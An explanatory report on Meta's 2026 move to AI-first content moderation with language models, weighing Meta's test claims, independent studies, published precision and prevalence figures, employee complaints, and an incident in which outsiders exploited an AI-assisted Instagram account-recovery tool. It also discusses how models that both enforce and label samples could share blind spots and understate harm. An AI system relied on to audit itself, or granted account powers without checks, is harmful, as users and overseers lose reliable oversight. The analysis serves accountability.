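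2. The system has to meet specific accuracy benchmarks. Meta also evaluates its consistency, effectiveness and fairness.
3. Meta deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than current methods.
4. After deployment, Meta keeps measuring accuracy, watches for unexpected changes and corrects the system if problems arise.

This process is sensible, but Meta has published very little from it. It did not disclose the benchmarks, the results of the fairness checks, the error rates for each rule and language, or whether any system had failed.

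Most of the March results appear to come from systems in live use rather than from the first step, because an AI can stop 5,000 scams a day or reduce the number of bad ads people see only if it is already acting on real accounts and ads. The solicitation result is the closest to the comparison in the first step, but Meta compared that system with its "review teams" and did not say whether they were its most experienced reviewers. So outsiders have seen some effects of the new systems, but not the evidence Meta used to decide to switch them on.

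The meaning of "better" is also unclear. Suppose a system catches twice as many violations as reviewers do but makes slightly more mistakes. It would fail if Meta required it to beat reviewers on both measures, but it might pass if Meta combined them into one score. A system could also do better than reviewers in English but worse in Maltese. Meta did not say whether it would then use the system in both languages, in English only or in neither.

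Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). They particularly wanted to know how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones. Meta promised to continue sharing what it learned, "including both successes and challenges", but all the results it published in March were successes.

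## How do language models take over work from classifiers and reviewers?

Meta built the AI systems it announced in March 2026 on large language models, according to Bloomberg. A language model can compare a post with a written rule, much as a human reviewer does, so Meta can use it for work that used to need a person. In 2025 Meta used these models mainly to check decisions and clear harmless posts from its review queues. By June 2026 the models had reportedly replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Independent tests suggest language models find many violations that existing software misses, but also flag a fair number of harmless posts and handle some groups' speech badly.

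### How a language model judges a post

A classifier learns one rule from examples. To build one for bullying, a company collects posts that reviewers have labelled as bullying or not, and adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. The finished classifier does not use the text of the rule. If the company changes the rule, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

A language model has already learned from a huge amount of general text, so it can follow written instructions that arrive together with the post. For the photo of a former classmate with an insulting caption, the process would go roughly like this:

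1. Software assembles a prompt from the bullying rule, the photo, the caption and any useful context. The context might include whether the classmate personally reported the post, because parts of the rule require that.
2. The model calculates how probable each answer is. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma, for example, gives probabilities for "Yes, this breaks the rule" and "No". Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, counted a post as a violation if the probability of "Yes" was above 0.5.
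3. Many models can also name the rule and write a short reason for the verdict.
4. Other software uses the verdict to remove the post, leave it up or send it to a person.

A threshold is still involved, since someone has to decide how probable a violation must be before Meta acts.

Meta has not published its prompts, and its procedure may differ. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy, nearly nine times as many as in the policy of Bluesky, a much smaller social network. Meta may not need to include all of that text in every prompt, because it has trained its models on the Community Standards.

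A model's written reason could help a reviewer or a user who appeals, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. Chance and Chang gave several models definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" uses of slurs. The models used words from those definitions to justify both verdicts. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

### Why this could reduce both kinds of error

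Raising a classifier's removal threshold reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations, because the classifier can give harmless and violating posts the same score. Suppose it scores both "I'll kill you tonight" and "I'll kill you at Mario Kart tonight" at 0.8. Any threshold removes both posts or neither. A language model that recognises the video game might give the threat 0.9 and the joke 0.1. A threshold between those scores would then remove only the threat, so Meta would avoid a wrongful removal without missing a violation.

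This works only if the model can tell the two posts apart. In one test, Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed slurs are not violations. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But Chance and Chang concluded that the model had become more lenient in general without getting better at distinguishing the two, so the added statement had much the same effect as raising the threshold.

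### From second opinions to half of review requests

The first use of language models that Meta announced, in January 2025, was to give a second opinion on some posts before removing them. Majumdar and colleagues' results suggest how much this might help. In a sample of posts that Bluesky's moderation system had flagged, they judged about 16% harmless. Google's Gemini 3.5 also flagged roughly two-thirds of those harmless posts. For every 1,000 flagged posts, it would have correctly cleared about 50 of the 163 harmless ones and wrongly cleared about 25 of the 837 that broke the rules. Precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, would have risen from 84% to 88%, a useful but fairly modest gain.

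By May 2025 Meta was also using language models to clear harmless posts from its review queues. If a model wrongly clears a post that breaks the rules, no reviewer sees it and it stays up. Meta said the models were starting to do better than people in "select policy areas", which it did not name.

In December 2025 Meta reported a test in which language models did better than both its existing software and its reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonation. The task suits language models because an account's name alone is weak evidence of impersonation. Meta later explained that its AI also considers profile details and posting patterns, which a reviewer might not have time to check.

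Meta introduced the term "AI-first enforcement" in March 2026 but did not define it. It presumably means that a model makes the initial decision and passes some cases to people. Before that, language models had mostly supported a process built around classifiers and reviewers.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta wanted to replace more of them by the end of the year, and AI might handle more than 90% of the work for some types of content. Other outlets' accounts of the article differ on when Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. The Ukrainian Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* and the Chinese 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) give "this year", meaning 2026.

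The later date is more likely. In December 2025 Meta still said it had recently been testing the more advanced models, and it expected the transition to take "the next few years". If the Financial Times figure is right, the models were handling half of all review requests about six months later.

Half of review requests is much less than half of enforcement, because software already handled most removals without review. It may not include half of the difficult decisions either. A model replaces a request for human review whether it clears an obviously harmless post or removes a hateful one. Since Meta began with posts it was confident were harmless, easy cases may make up much of the half.

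Cost helps explain why Meta uses language models for the review queues first. Majumdar and colleagues paid about $49 to have Gemini check 4,000 posts against Bluesky's full policy, or 1.2 cents a post. At that rate, checking 2 million posts a day, roughly what Meta's reviewers handled in late 2021, would cost about $9 million a year. Checking everything people post on Facebook and Instagram would cost around $10 billion a year, even assuming only 200 billion items a quarter. Meta surely pays a lower rate, and many items are short comments, but the difference is large enough that cheap classifiers will probably keep doing the first pass over new posts.

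People familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that the shift could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta said it aimed to use the technology better, not to cut costs.

### Training on past decisions

Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeal decisions are useful for training because they provide the correct answer, or at least a second opinion, on disputed posts.

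A model trained on human decisions can make fewer mistakes than the people who made them. Reviewers get tired, misread things, and differ from one another, but a model trained on many thousands of their decisions can learn the general pattern without most of the individual errors. If Meta scores both models and reviewers against its most experienced reviewers, a model can score higher than ordinary reviewers just by agreeing with the experts more often.

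The model will also learn any mistakes that reviewers tend to share. If reviewers regularly misunderstand a dialect, a model trained on their decisions will probably make the same errors. If similar reviewers also decide the right answers for a test, the test would count those errors as correct.

Past decisions also go out of date when the rules change, as they did in January 2025. In principle, Meta can just give a language model the new rules, but heavy training on one set of rules can make a model worse at applying another.

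Majumdar and colleagues found an example of this in Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta released for checking chatbot conversations. Even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Llama Guard's F1 score on randomly chosen posts was 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose Llama model Meta built it from. Meta's internal models may adapt better, particularly if Meta retrains them after each rule change, but Meta can't assume that editing the prompt is enough.

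### The switch from Gemini to Muse Spark

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for some of its AI moderation, but the Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Meta had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) adds that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply enough computing capacity, and that Meta wanted to depend less on outside companies.

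Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). It had published its March test results almost three weeks earlier, without saying which models produced them. If Meta used Gemini for some of those results, they are poor evidence about Muse Spark.

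Changing the model can change the decisions even if the rules stay the same. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 flagged more than twice as many harmless posts as Gemini 3.5 did, with the same instructions and the same randomly chosen posts. Meta says every model must meet its accuracy benchmarks before deployment, and that should apply to replacements. But the average results it has given since aren't broken down by model.

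### Fewer reviewers, fewer labels

When a reviewer removes a post and records the rule it broke, Meta gets a label it can use for training. As language models take over more reviews, Meta gets fewer of these labels from its everyday work.

The remaining labels will also be less typical, because people will mostly review difficult cases and appeals. Reviewers can find wrongful removals through appeals, but users can challenge a decision to leave a post up only if they reported it, and many violations go unreported.

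Meta could use the models' own verdicts as training labels, but this risks repeating their errors. If drug dealers adopt a new code word that the model doesn't recognise, it may label their posts harmless, and the next model will learn from those labels that the word is harmless. Someone who knows what the word means has to correct at least some of the labels.

Meta could check its models by having people label random samples, as they already do when it estimates precision and prevalence, but it would also have to seek out extra examples from small languages to notice that a model was failing there. If Meta paid for 10,000 labels a day, it would have plenty to measure overall accuracy. Spread evenly over 100 languages and 20 rules, though, those labels would come to only five a day for each combination, and a purely random sample would provide far fewer for small languages.

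Meta also plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If similar models both enforce the rules and label the samples, a violation they miss could stay up and also be left out of the prevalence estimate. Aswad and colleagues wrote that the shift to AI "requires an increase in data gathering and assessment", which is hard to reconcile with relying on whatever labels a smaller review operation produces.

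Meta's 2025 changes to reviewer training also affected how people label posts. A model trained on older decisions would have learned the older way of labelling, so Meta needs many recent labels.

### Independent tests

Majumdar and colleagues' test is the closest to a platform's everyday work. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and often images. Two of the researchers independently labelled each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. They gave the policy and the posts to several models. In one group of posts, a random sample, only 2.7% broke the rules. The table converts the models' precision and recall for that group into approximate numbers per 1,000 posts.

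| System | Rule-breaking posts found, out of 27 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 16 | 35 |

The language models found five or six times as many violations as Bluesky's system, but in doing so they made more mistakes. Meta promises to reduce both missed violations and mistakes. Bluesky's system was very cautious, so Meta's classifiers would be a different baseline. The sample also contained fewer than 30 violations, so small differences between the models don't mean much.

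The same model can look much more accurate on a different set of posts. Gemini's precision was 55% on random posts but 88% on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, because most of the flagged posts did break the rules. Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which posts Meta tested them on. A model that does well on posts waiting for review could still remove many harmless posts if Meta let it scan everything.

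More detailed instructions roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged, bringing it closer to the human rate. Even so, 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received. Both can be true because most posts are harmless on any reading of the policy. If a model flags 4% of posts instead of 8%, up to 96% of its decisions can stay the same.

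Some of the disagreements had no clear right answer. Gemma treated a crude insult that mentioned Christ as religious intolerance, while Qwen called it rude. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in cases like this, they often disagreed. The study also has two limitations that matter for Meta, because it did not test for bias between groups and it judged each post without the conversation around it.

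Chance and Chang tested for bias directly, using slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Each of their 300 posts contained a slur against Black people, gay people or women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang compared the annotators' majority label with the output of eight AI systems, four of them general language models and four built for moderation.

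On Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was below zero, and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after receiving explicit definitions. The same definitions made two other models worse.

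Asking the models again did not help. Those that gave reasons gave nearly the same ones in each of three runs, and three of the models repeated themselves almost word for word. Consistency is valuable in enforcement because two people who post the same thing should get the same result. But a consistent model also repeats its mistakes, so one misunderstanding can affect everyone who uses a word in a particular way.

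These results suggest that Meta's systems could make similar errors, but they don't measure how often that happens. Chance and Chang used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and some of the moderation systems were designed for chatbot conversations. The annotators also had an advantage over the models, because they assumed that the author belonged to the group in question, while the models had only the text. Meta could give its models more context, such as the author's profile and earlier replies. That might help a great deal with reclaimed slurs, but it would also mean using software to infer people's race or sexuality from their accounts.

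One argument for using AI in other languages is that reviewers are scarce. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI scored tweets and people reviewed some of them. With the best publicly available models and the number of moderators that platforms reported, the system prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce exposure in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Automation without reviewers either removed too many harmless tweets or missed too much hate speech.

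A language model that judged Arabic as well as a trained reviewer could make up for much of that shortage, but models tend to be weakest in the languages that need the most help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research showing that they work substantially better in English, and that how well they detect hate speech varies greatly across 15 African languages. Most safety tests also leave out posts that mix languages in one sentence or write one language in another's script.

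OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini covers more than 50 languages, but *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) describes its support for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese as significantly weaker. Meta's newer models may have narrowed this gap, but Harrison Dupré reports that some Meta employees still complained in November 2026 that the company's AI struggled with nuance outside English.

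## How has AI-led enforcement performed since March 2026?

Enforcement became somewhat more accurate in the first half of 2026, according to Meta's own averages. People saw less nudity on Facebook but more violence on both Facebook and Instagram. AI probably contributed to the improvements, but Meta has published nothing that separates AI's effect from other causes. Users and employees describe wrongful bans, failed appeals and poor decisions in languages other than English, problems that can get worse even while the averages improve.

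### Meta's figures for the first half of 2026

Meta began deploying its new systems in March, so the second quarter of 2026 was the first full quarter with them in use. The table compares Meta's figures for mid-2026 with those for late 2025.

| Measure | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | above 90% (Q3) | around 91% | None in its overview |
| Precision, Instagram | above 87% (Q3) | around 92% | None in its overview |
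| Prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4) | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4) | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4) | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Facebook's precision barely changed, while Instagram's error rate fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. If Meta removed as many items in a quarter as it did in the third quarter of 2025, it would now make about 43 million wrongful removals instead of 53 million. That is a worthwhile improvement, but Meta would still wrongly remove almost half a million items a day.

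The timing is consistent with AI having helped. Meta said its rate of mistakes was steady in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a bug, so most of Instagram's improvement probably came in 2026. But Meta had credited its progress in 2025 to work on its older systems, and that work could also have continued to reduce mistakes.

Precision can also rise just because spam makes up more of what Meta removes. If 95% of spam removals and 80% of other removals are correct, precision rises from 87.5% to about 91% when spam goes from half of removals to three-quarters. The figure may also cover a different set of actions than before, because Meta was working in December 2025 to include more of them.

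The fall in nudity is the best public evidence that language models have reduced the harmful content people see, because Meta attributes the fall to the models. Someone who scrolls past 200 Facebook posts a day would have seen a nudity violation about every five days in late 2025 and about once a week by mid-2026.

Even so, Facebook's nudity figure had also fallen at the end of 2024, which Meta attributed to adjustments to its older detection systems. Meta reported no comparable fall on Instagram, where the figure presumably stayed close to 0.09–0.11%. Meta may have deployed the models on Facebook first. Its overview also gave no precision figure for nudity alone, so the models could have closed the gaps partly by wrongly removing more paintings and breastfeeding photos.

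Views of violent content rose by five in every 10,000 on each platform, an increase of about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram. Facebook's figure is now slightly above its previous peak, in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's explanation is plausible, since wars and attacks produce a lot of violent footage. But one of Meta's aims for its new systems in March was to "respond faster to real-world events", which should help during a surge in such footage. The increase might have been larger without AI, or AI might have made no difference.

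Meta credits AI with the improvement and blames outside events for the deterioration. Both explanations may be right. Meta could have tested them by using its older systems on some users' posts for a few months and comparing the two groups, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes than people

By June 2026 Meta was citing a broader test result, saying that its language models on average made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Spokesman Daniel Roberts repeated both numbers in July, according to Constantin. In November the company gave the same numbers as the results of its "latest tests", so either it was still citing the same tests after five months or the models' advantage over reviewers had not grown.

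Meta did not publish its reviewers' error or detection rates, so the starting points here are only examples. If reviewers get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, a 13% reduction would lower that to 8.7. If they find 50 of every 100 violations, the models would find 55 and miss 45.

As with the solicitation result in March, wrongful removals may fall by less than the error rate, because the models also remove more posts. If reviewers wrongly removed 10 of the 100 posts they removed, the models would wrongly remove a little over nine, a fall of about 6%. Meta's wording could also mean that the *number* of mistakes fell by 13%, in which case the models would wrongly remove 8.7.

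At this scale, even a small percentage reduction in errors prevents many mistakes. If models now make a million decisions a day, about half as many as reviewers handled in 2021, and reviewers would have got 10% of them wrong, a 13% reduction in errors prevents 13,000 mistakes a day.

The test result fits Facebook's precision figures quite well, but not Instagram's. In the example, precision rises from 90% to between 91% and 92%, and Facebook's went from above 90% to around 91%. For Instagram, cutting a 13% error rate by 13% would leave 11.3%, or a precision of just under 89%, even if models made every decision, but Instagram reached about 92%. The models may improve on Meta's older classifiers by much more than they improve on its reviewers, or Instagram's precision in 2025 may have been well above 87%. If neither is true, something besides the models must have helped.

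The average may also combine very different results for different rules. If Meta averaged ten policy areas equally and one was sexual solicitation, where its AI had caught twice as much as reviewers, that area alone would account for the whole 10% gain in violations found. The other nine could have averaged no gain, with some getting worse. Meta has not explained how it calculates the average or which areas it includes.

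### Using AI to measure prevalence

Meta also plans to use AI to help estimate prevalence, and in March it said that its next reports would reflect this. Those reports contained the data for the first half of 2026, but neither Meta's overview of the data nor *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), the notice that announced it, mentions AI labelling. Readers therefore can't tell whether the fall in nudity and the rise in violence partly reflect a new way of labelling posts. A labelling change can have an effect of that size. Meta said that better reviewer training and workflows had raised Instagram's nudity figure by about as much in late 2025.

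AI could make it affordable to label the large samples that rare violations require. Researchers at Pinterest describe one such system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026):

1. Every day, software draws a sample of the content people viewed. It deliberately favours popular posts and posts that look risky, because those are the most informative.
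2. The calculation corrects for this. A post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate stays unbiased.
3. A language model that can handle images as well as text labels the sample, following a written version of the policy.
4. Staff validate the model against a "gold set", a collection of posts with trusted labels.

Meta could use larger samples to publish separate estimates for smaller languages. But even a very accurate labeller can distort the estimate when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million views are of rule-breaking posts, the true prevalence is 0.10%. A model that detects 80% of those violations and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the harmless views would count 800 real violations and about 500 false ones, for an estimated prevalence of 0.13%. That error of 0.03 percentage points is as large as the fall in nudity that Meta reported.

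If errors like these stay the same from one report to the next, the trend will still be roughly right. It is less reliable when Meta switches from people to AI between two reports, or replaces one model with another.

The error could be larger if similar models enforce the rules and label the samples. For example, if careful human labellers would find 1,000 violations that the enforcement model had missed in a million views (0.10%), a labelling model that shared half of the enforcement model's blind spots would find only 500 and report a prevalence of 0.05%. Meta could then announce that it had halved the amount of harmful content people see, even though they were seeing as much as before.

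A gold set protects against this only if people label it independently and it contains enough of the kinds of posts the model misses. Meta could also have people and AI label the same sample for one or two quarters and publish both results.

Precision is less exposed to the problem for now, because Meta says people label the samples used to measure it, and in March the company announced AI labelling only for prevalence. But precision doesn't reflect violations that stay up. Prevalence is the only measure Meta publishes that does, so there is no good substitute if prevalence becomes less reliable.

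### Disabled accounts in 2026

In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin recounts the case from a New York Times investigation published in July.

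Athenia Rodney lost the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group she had run for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and restored it a second time.

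More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The signatures are a sign of unhappiness with the process and don't measure how many bans were wrong.

Roberts replied that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times asked about. He said AI was helping Meta make fewer mistakes and protect people's accounts. If he is right, the bans are not evidence against the new language models, and they give Meta a reason to replace the older tools sooner. They also show that the older tools were still making serious mistakes after more than a year of work to reduce such mistakes.

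The reply doesn't mention the appeals. Constantin says Hanson's appeal was rejected automatically. On 19 March, Meta promised that people would make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Hanson may have appealed before that date, so her case doesn't prove that Meta broke the promise. However, Meta has published no figures on how many of these appeals a person decides.

Roberts also cited the 13% figure in response to the complaints about accounts. In Meta's fuller November statement, the figure refers to enforcement "against violating content". A ban can result from several old strikes or from suspicious logins, so a model that judges individual posts better might not make bans more accurate.

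### What Meta's employees describe

In June, an insider told the Financial Times that the language models still removed harmless posts or "shadow-banned" them, making them hard to find without telling the person who shared them. According to The Decoder, the insider also saw too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Critics inside Meta also complained that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, heise reported. Meta rejected the criticism and pointed to its test results.

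Shadow-bans might not appear in those results or in the precision figure, because Meta can make a post hard to find without removing it.

Employees who spoke to The Guardian in November were harsher. Harrison Dupré reports that one called the situation "really a mess". This person had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Others described "skeleton teams" with two-thirds or even half of their former staff. They said AI often missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

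Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional. It said that everyone was subject to the same rules, that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy were "baseless", and that users could appeal. It again cited the 13% and 10% figures. None of this directly answers the complaint about languages, because an overall average can improve while some languages get worse:

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
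|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 9,000 | 900 | 675 |
| Less widely spoken languages | 1,000 | 100 | 195 |
| All languages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

In this invented example, AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as in Meta's tests, but almost twice as many in the less widely spoken languages. Mistakes could also rise for people who use reclaimed slurs, or for any other group that makes up a small share of the decisions, even as they fall overall. The employees and Meta could therefore both be right.

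The employees' accounts have limits. They are anonymous and contain no error rates, people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the replacement harshly, and people who are satisfied with the new systems have less reason to talk to journalists. But employees can see failures that no published figure covers, and their complaint about languages agrees with independent research, which has repeatedly found that language models perform worse outside English. Meta says its precision samples cover multiple languages, so it should be able to publish at least some results by language, which would be much better evidence than either the average or the employees' accounts.

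Other reporting concerns violations that stayed up. Futurism's Harrison Dupré writes that the outlet had recently found AI-generated videos of physical child abuse and of the sexual abuse of girls and young women on Meta's platforms. Meta had failed to remove such videos even when users reported them and it didn't have to find them itself. A handful of examples can't show how common these failures are, but the violations are serious.

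### The Instagram breach

Meta's AI support tools, which it promoted in March alongside the enforcement plan, had a security failure. Outsiders exploited a vulnerability in an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts to break into other people's accounts. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery by Meta to 31 May, more than six weeks later.

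Constantin and Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) both give a higher number, about 34,000. These press reports may use a broader definition. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, counts only people who had not turned on two-factor authentication and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta described even this count as an upper limit, because some of the logins may have come from the real owners.

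Meta wrote that the AI tool "worked properly" and blamed a bug in a separate piece of code. The company switched the tool off the day it discovered the problem, secured the affected accounts, and promised to fix the bug before bringing the tool back. It also began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other platforms. Android Authority points out that Meta paused only this one tool and continued its wider push into AI.

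If Meta's explanation is correct, the breach is little evidence of how well language models judge posts, and more relevant to how carefully Meta gives automated systems power over people's accounts. An employee handling recovery requests might have noticed something odd after a few of them, but the tool kept helping intruders for weeks. Account security also affects enforcement, because Meta may punish the owner for what a hacker posts. That apparently happened to Rodney, although nothing connects her case to this breach.

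### Ads that lead to child abuse material

In October 2026, Meta announced that it was using a new language model against ads that look harmless but that it strongly suspects of "covertly directing people to illegal content or harmful activity" (MediaPost, *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads*, 2026).

Ads like these are hard for older tools to detect, because there may be nothing wrong with the picture or the text. A language model could consider the wording, the advertiser and the destination together, much as Meta's AI did with the fake sporting goods store. Mistakes are also more likely, because the model acts on a suspicion about where an ad leads rather than on anything visibly illegal in it. Honest advertisers could face a very damaging accusation and lose their accounts.

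Meta made the announcement after outsiders found such advertising twice in three months. In July, the BBC reported finding paid ads promoting child abuse on Instagram. Meta replied that it had not "knowingly and deliberately" targeted ads featuring children, and that it had removed the ads, accounts and web addresses involved, according to MediaPost's *Meta Says It Did Not 'Knowingly' Run Ads Promoting Child Abuse* (2026). In September, the Tech Transparency Project reported finding more than 300 ads with suspected AI-generated abuse imagery.

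The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) adds that those ads reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September and took down the rest after learning of them from outside the company. This gives a rare, rough estimate of recall, about 50% for this group of ads, and even the ads Meta caught may have run for some time first. The group is small and the Tech Transparency Project did not choose it at random, so the share could be quite different for other ads.

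Meta has not published results for the new model. With the announcement, it released figures on child exploitation content on Facebook and Instagram for the first half of the year. Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* reports that Meta acted on 5.3 million such items in India, over 98% before any user reported them. Those figures end in June, so they can't show whether the October measures work. The proactive rate is also a poor test because it excludes content that Meta misses. Meta removed half of the 300 ads by itself, and if no user had reported any of them, its proactive rate would have been 100%.

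Scam ads also remain a problem, although some of Meta's most encouraging test results in March involved scams. On 3 December 2026, the European Union's top regulator told Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads or face a possible fine (ABC News, 2026, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). The findings are preliminary and concern Meta's handling of scam ads as a whole rather than its language models in particular. The regulator wants Meta to verify advertisers better and make scam ads easier to report (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*), both of which Meta could do without improving its AI.

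## Does the move to AI continue the 2025 changes or reverse them?

The move to AI continues most of the aims of the 2025 changes but reverses much of the method. Meta still prioritizes the same serious harms and promises fewer mistakes. But in January 2025 it blamed automated scanning for many of its mistakes and promised more human checks. Since March 2026 it has been giving more decisions to AI and planning to rely on fewer outside reviewers.

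Meta can reconcile the 2025 changes with the move to AI by arguing that its older software was the problem and that language models do better. This is plausible for scams, but Meta has not shown it for insults or political arguments. Saving money was probably also a motive, although Meta denies that it was the reason.

### The two programmes compared

| | 2025 changes | 2026 move to AI |
|---|---|---|
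| Priority harms | Terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams | The same list |
| Promised result | Fewer mistakes, at the price of more missed violations | Fewer mistakes and fewer missed violations |
| Rules | Much looser on hateful conduct | The 2025 rules, with small changes |
| Less severe violations | Meta waits for a user report | No change announced |
| Older automated systems | Meta turns some off and raises the thresholds of others | Meta replaces them where new models do better |
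| Language models | A second opinion before some removals | The initial decision on many posts |
| Human review | More appeals staff, and several reviewers for some removals | Fewer vendor reviewers, with people keeping the hardest decisions |

The use of language models began with the 2025 changes. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* points out that most reactions to the January announcement concerned fact-checking and hate speech, although Meta had also made clear that it would use more generative AI while cutting back other automated moderation. On this reading, Meta rejected only its older automated systems, and not always permanently. When it listed the systems it had turned off by May 2025, it said they would stay off "while we focus on improving them".

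By December 2025, the two programmes overlapped. Meta used the same report to publish its first precision figures and to say it expected to need less human review.

The change in the models' role matters because a model that makes the initial decision can both cause wrongful removals and leave up posts that break the rules. A model that gives a second opinion before a removal can wrongly save a post, but it can't cause additional wrongful removals, because it can only stop the removal or let it go ahead.

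Replacing people also weakens the safeguard of having several reviewers agree. If two people each wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1% of them. Running the same model twice would help little, because models tend to give the same answer again, as Chance and Chang found with slurs. Meta could use two different models, but they might make the same mistakes.

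In January 2025, Meta promised extra staff for appeals. In March 2026 it said that people would continue to play a key role in appeals, but it didn't promise to add more, and it mentioned only appeals over disabled accounts. It might still have more people working on appeals than in 2024.

### Are better models the answer?

The argument that reconciles the two programmes is roughly that Meta's classifiers couldn't tell a threat from a joke, so scanning everything with them produced too many wrongful removals. With those tools, the best way to reduce mistakes was to scan less and require more confidence. Language models can read the rule and use more of the context, so on this argument Meta can now automate more decisions and still make fewer mistakes.

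Meta can consistently stop using a faulty enforcement system and later adopt a better one. Independent tests also support part of the argument, since language models found several times as many violations as Bluesky's existing system did. But how accurate the models need to be depends a lot on what Meta uses them for.

A model in a review queue has to do better than the reviewers it replaces on the same posts. For contested speech, it has to apply distinctions such as the one between "killers" and "kill" at least as reliably as a trained person, in every language where Meta uses it. Most posts in a queue are there because a user or a classifier already suspected something, which makes the task easier. Meta's average of 13% fewer mistakes suggests that its models meet the standard overall, but they could still do worse than reviewers on hate speech.

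Scanning everything people post is much harder. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are bullying and a model finds 600 of them. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag only about 67 of the 999,000 other posts, or one in 15,000. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky posts, Gemini wrongly flagged about one harmless post in 65.

That is more than 200 times too many. The comparison is harsh, because Bluesky has different rules, and Meta could train its own model, set a higher threshold, or use a cheaper classifier to pick out suspicious posts first. Still, a model can be better than a tired reviewer but far too inaccurate to search a whole platform for insults.

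Meta has not published results that would settle this for either use. Its March tests did not cover hate speech, bullying or political speech, and it did not break down its later averages by rule. The argument that the two changes are consistent is therefore unproven for the kind of speech that Zuckerberg and Kaplan said they wanted to protect.

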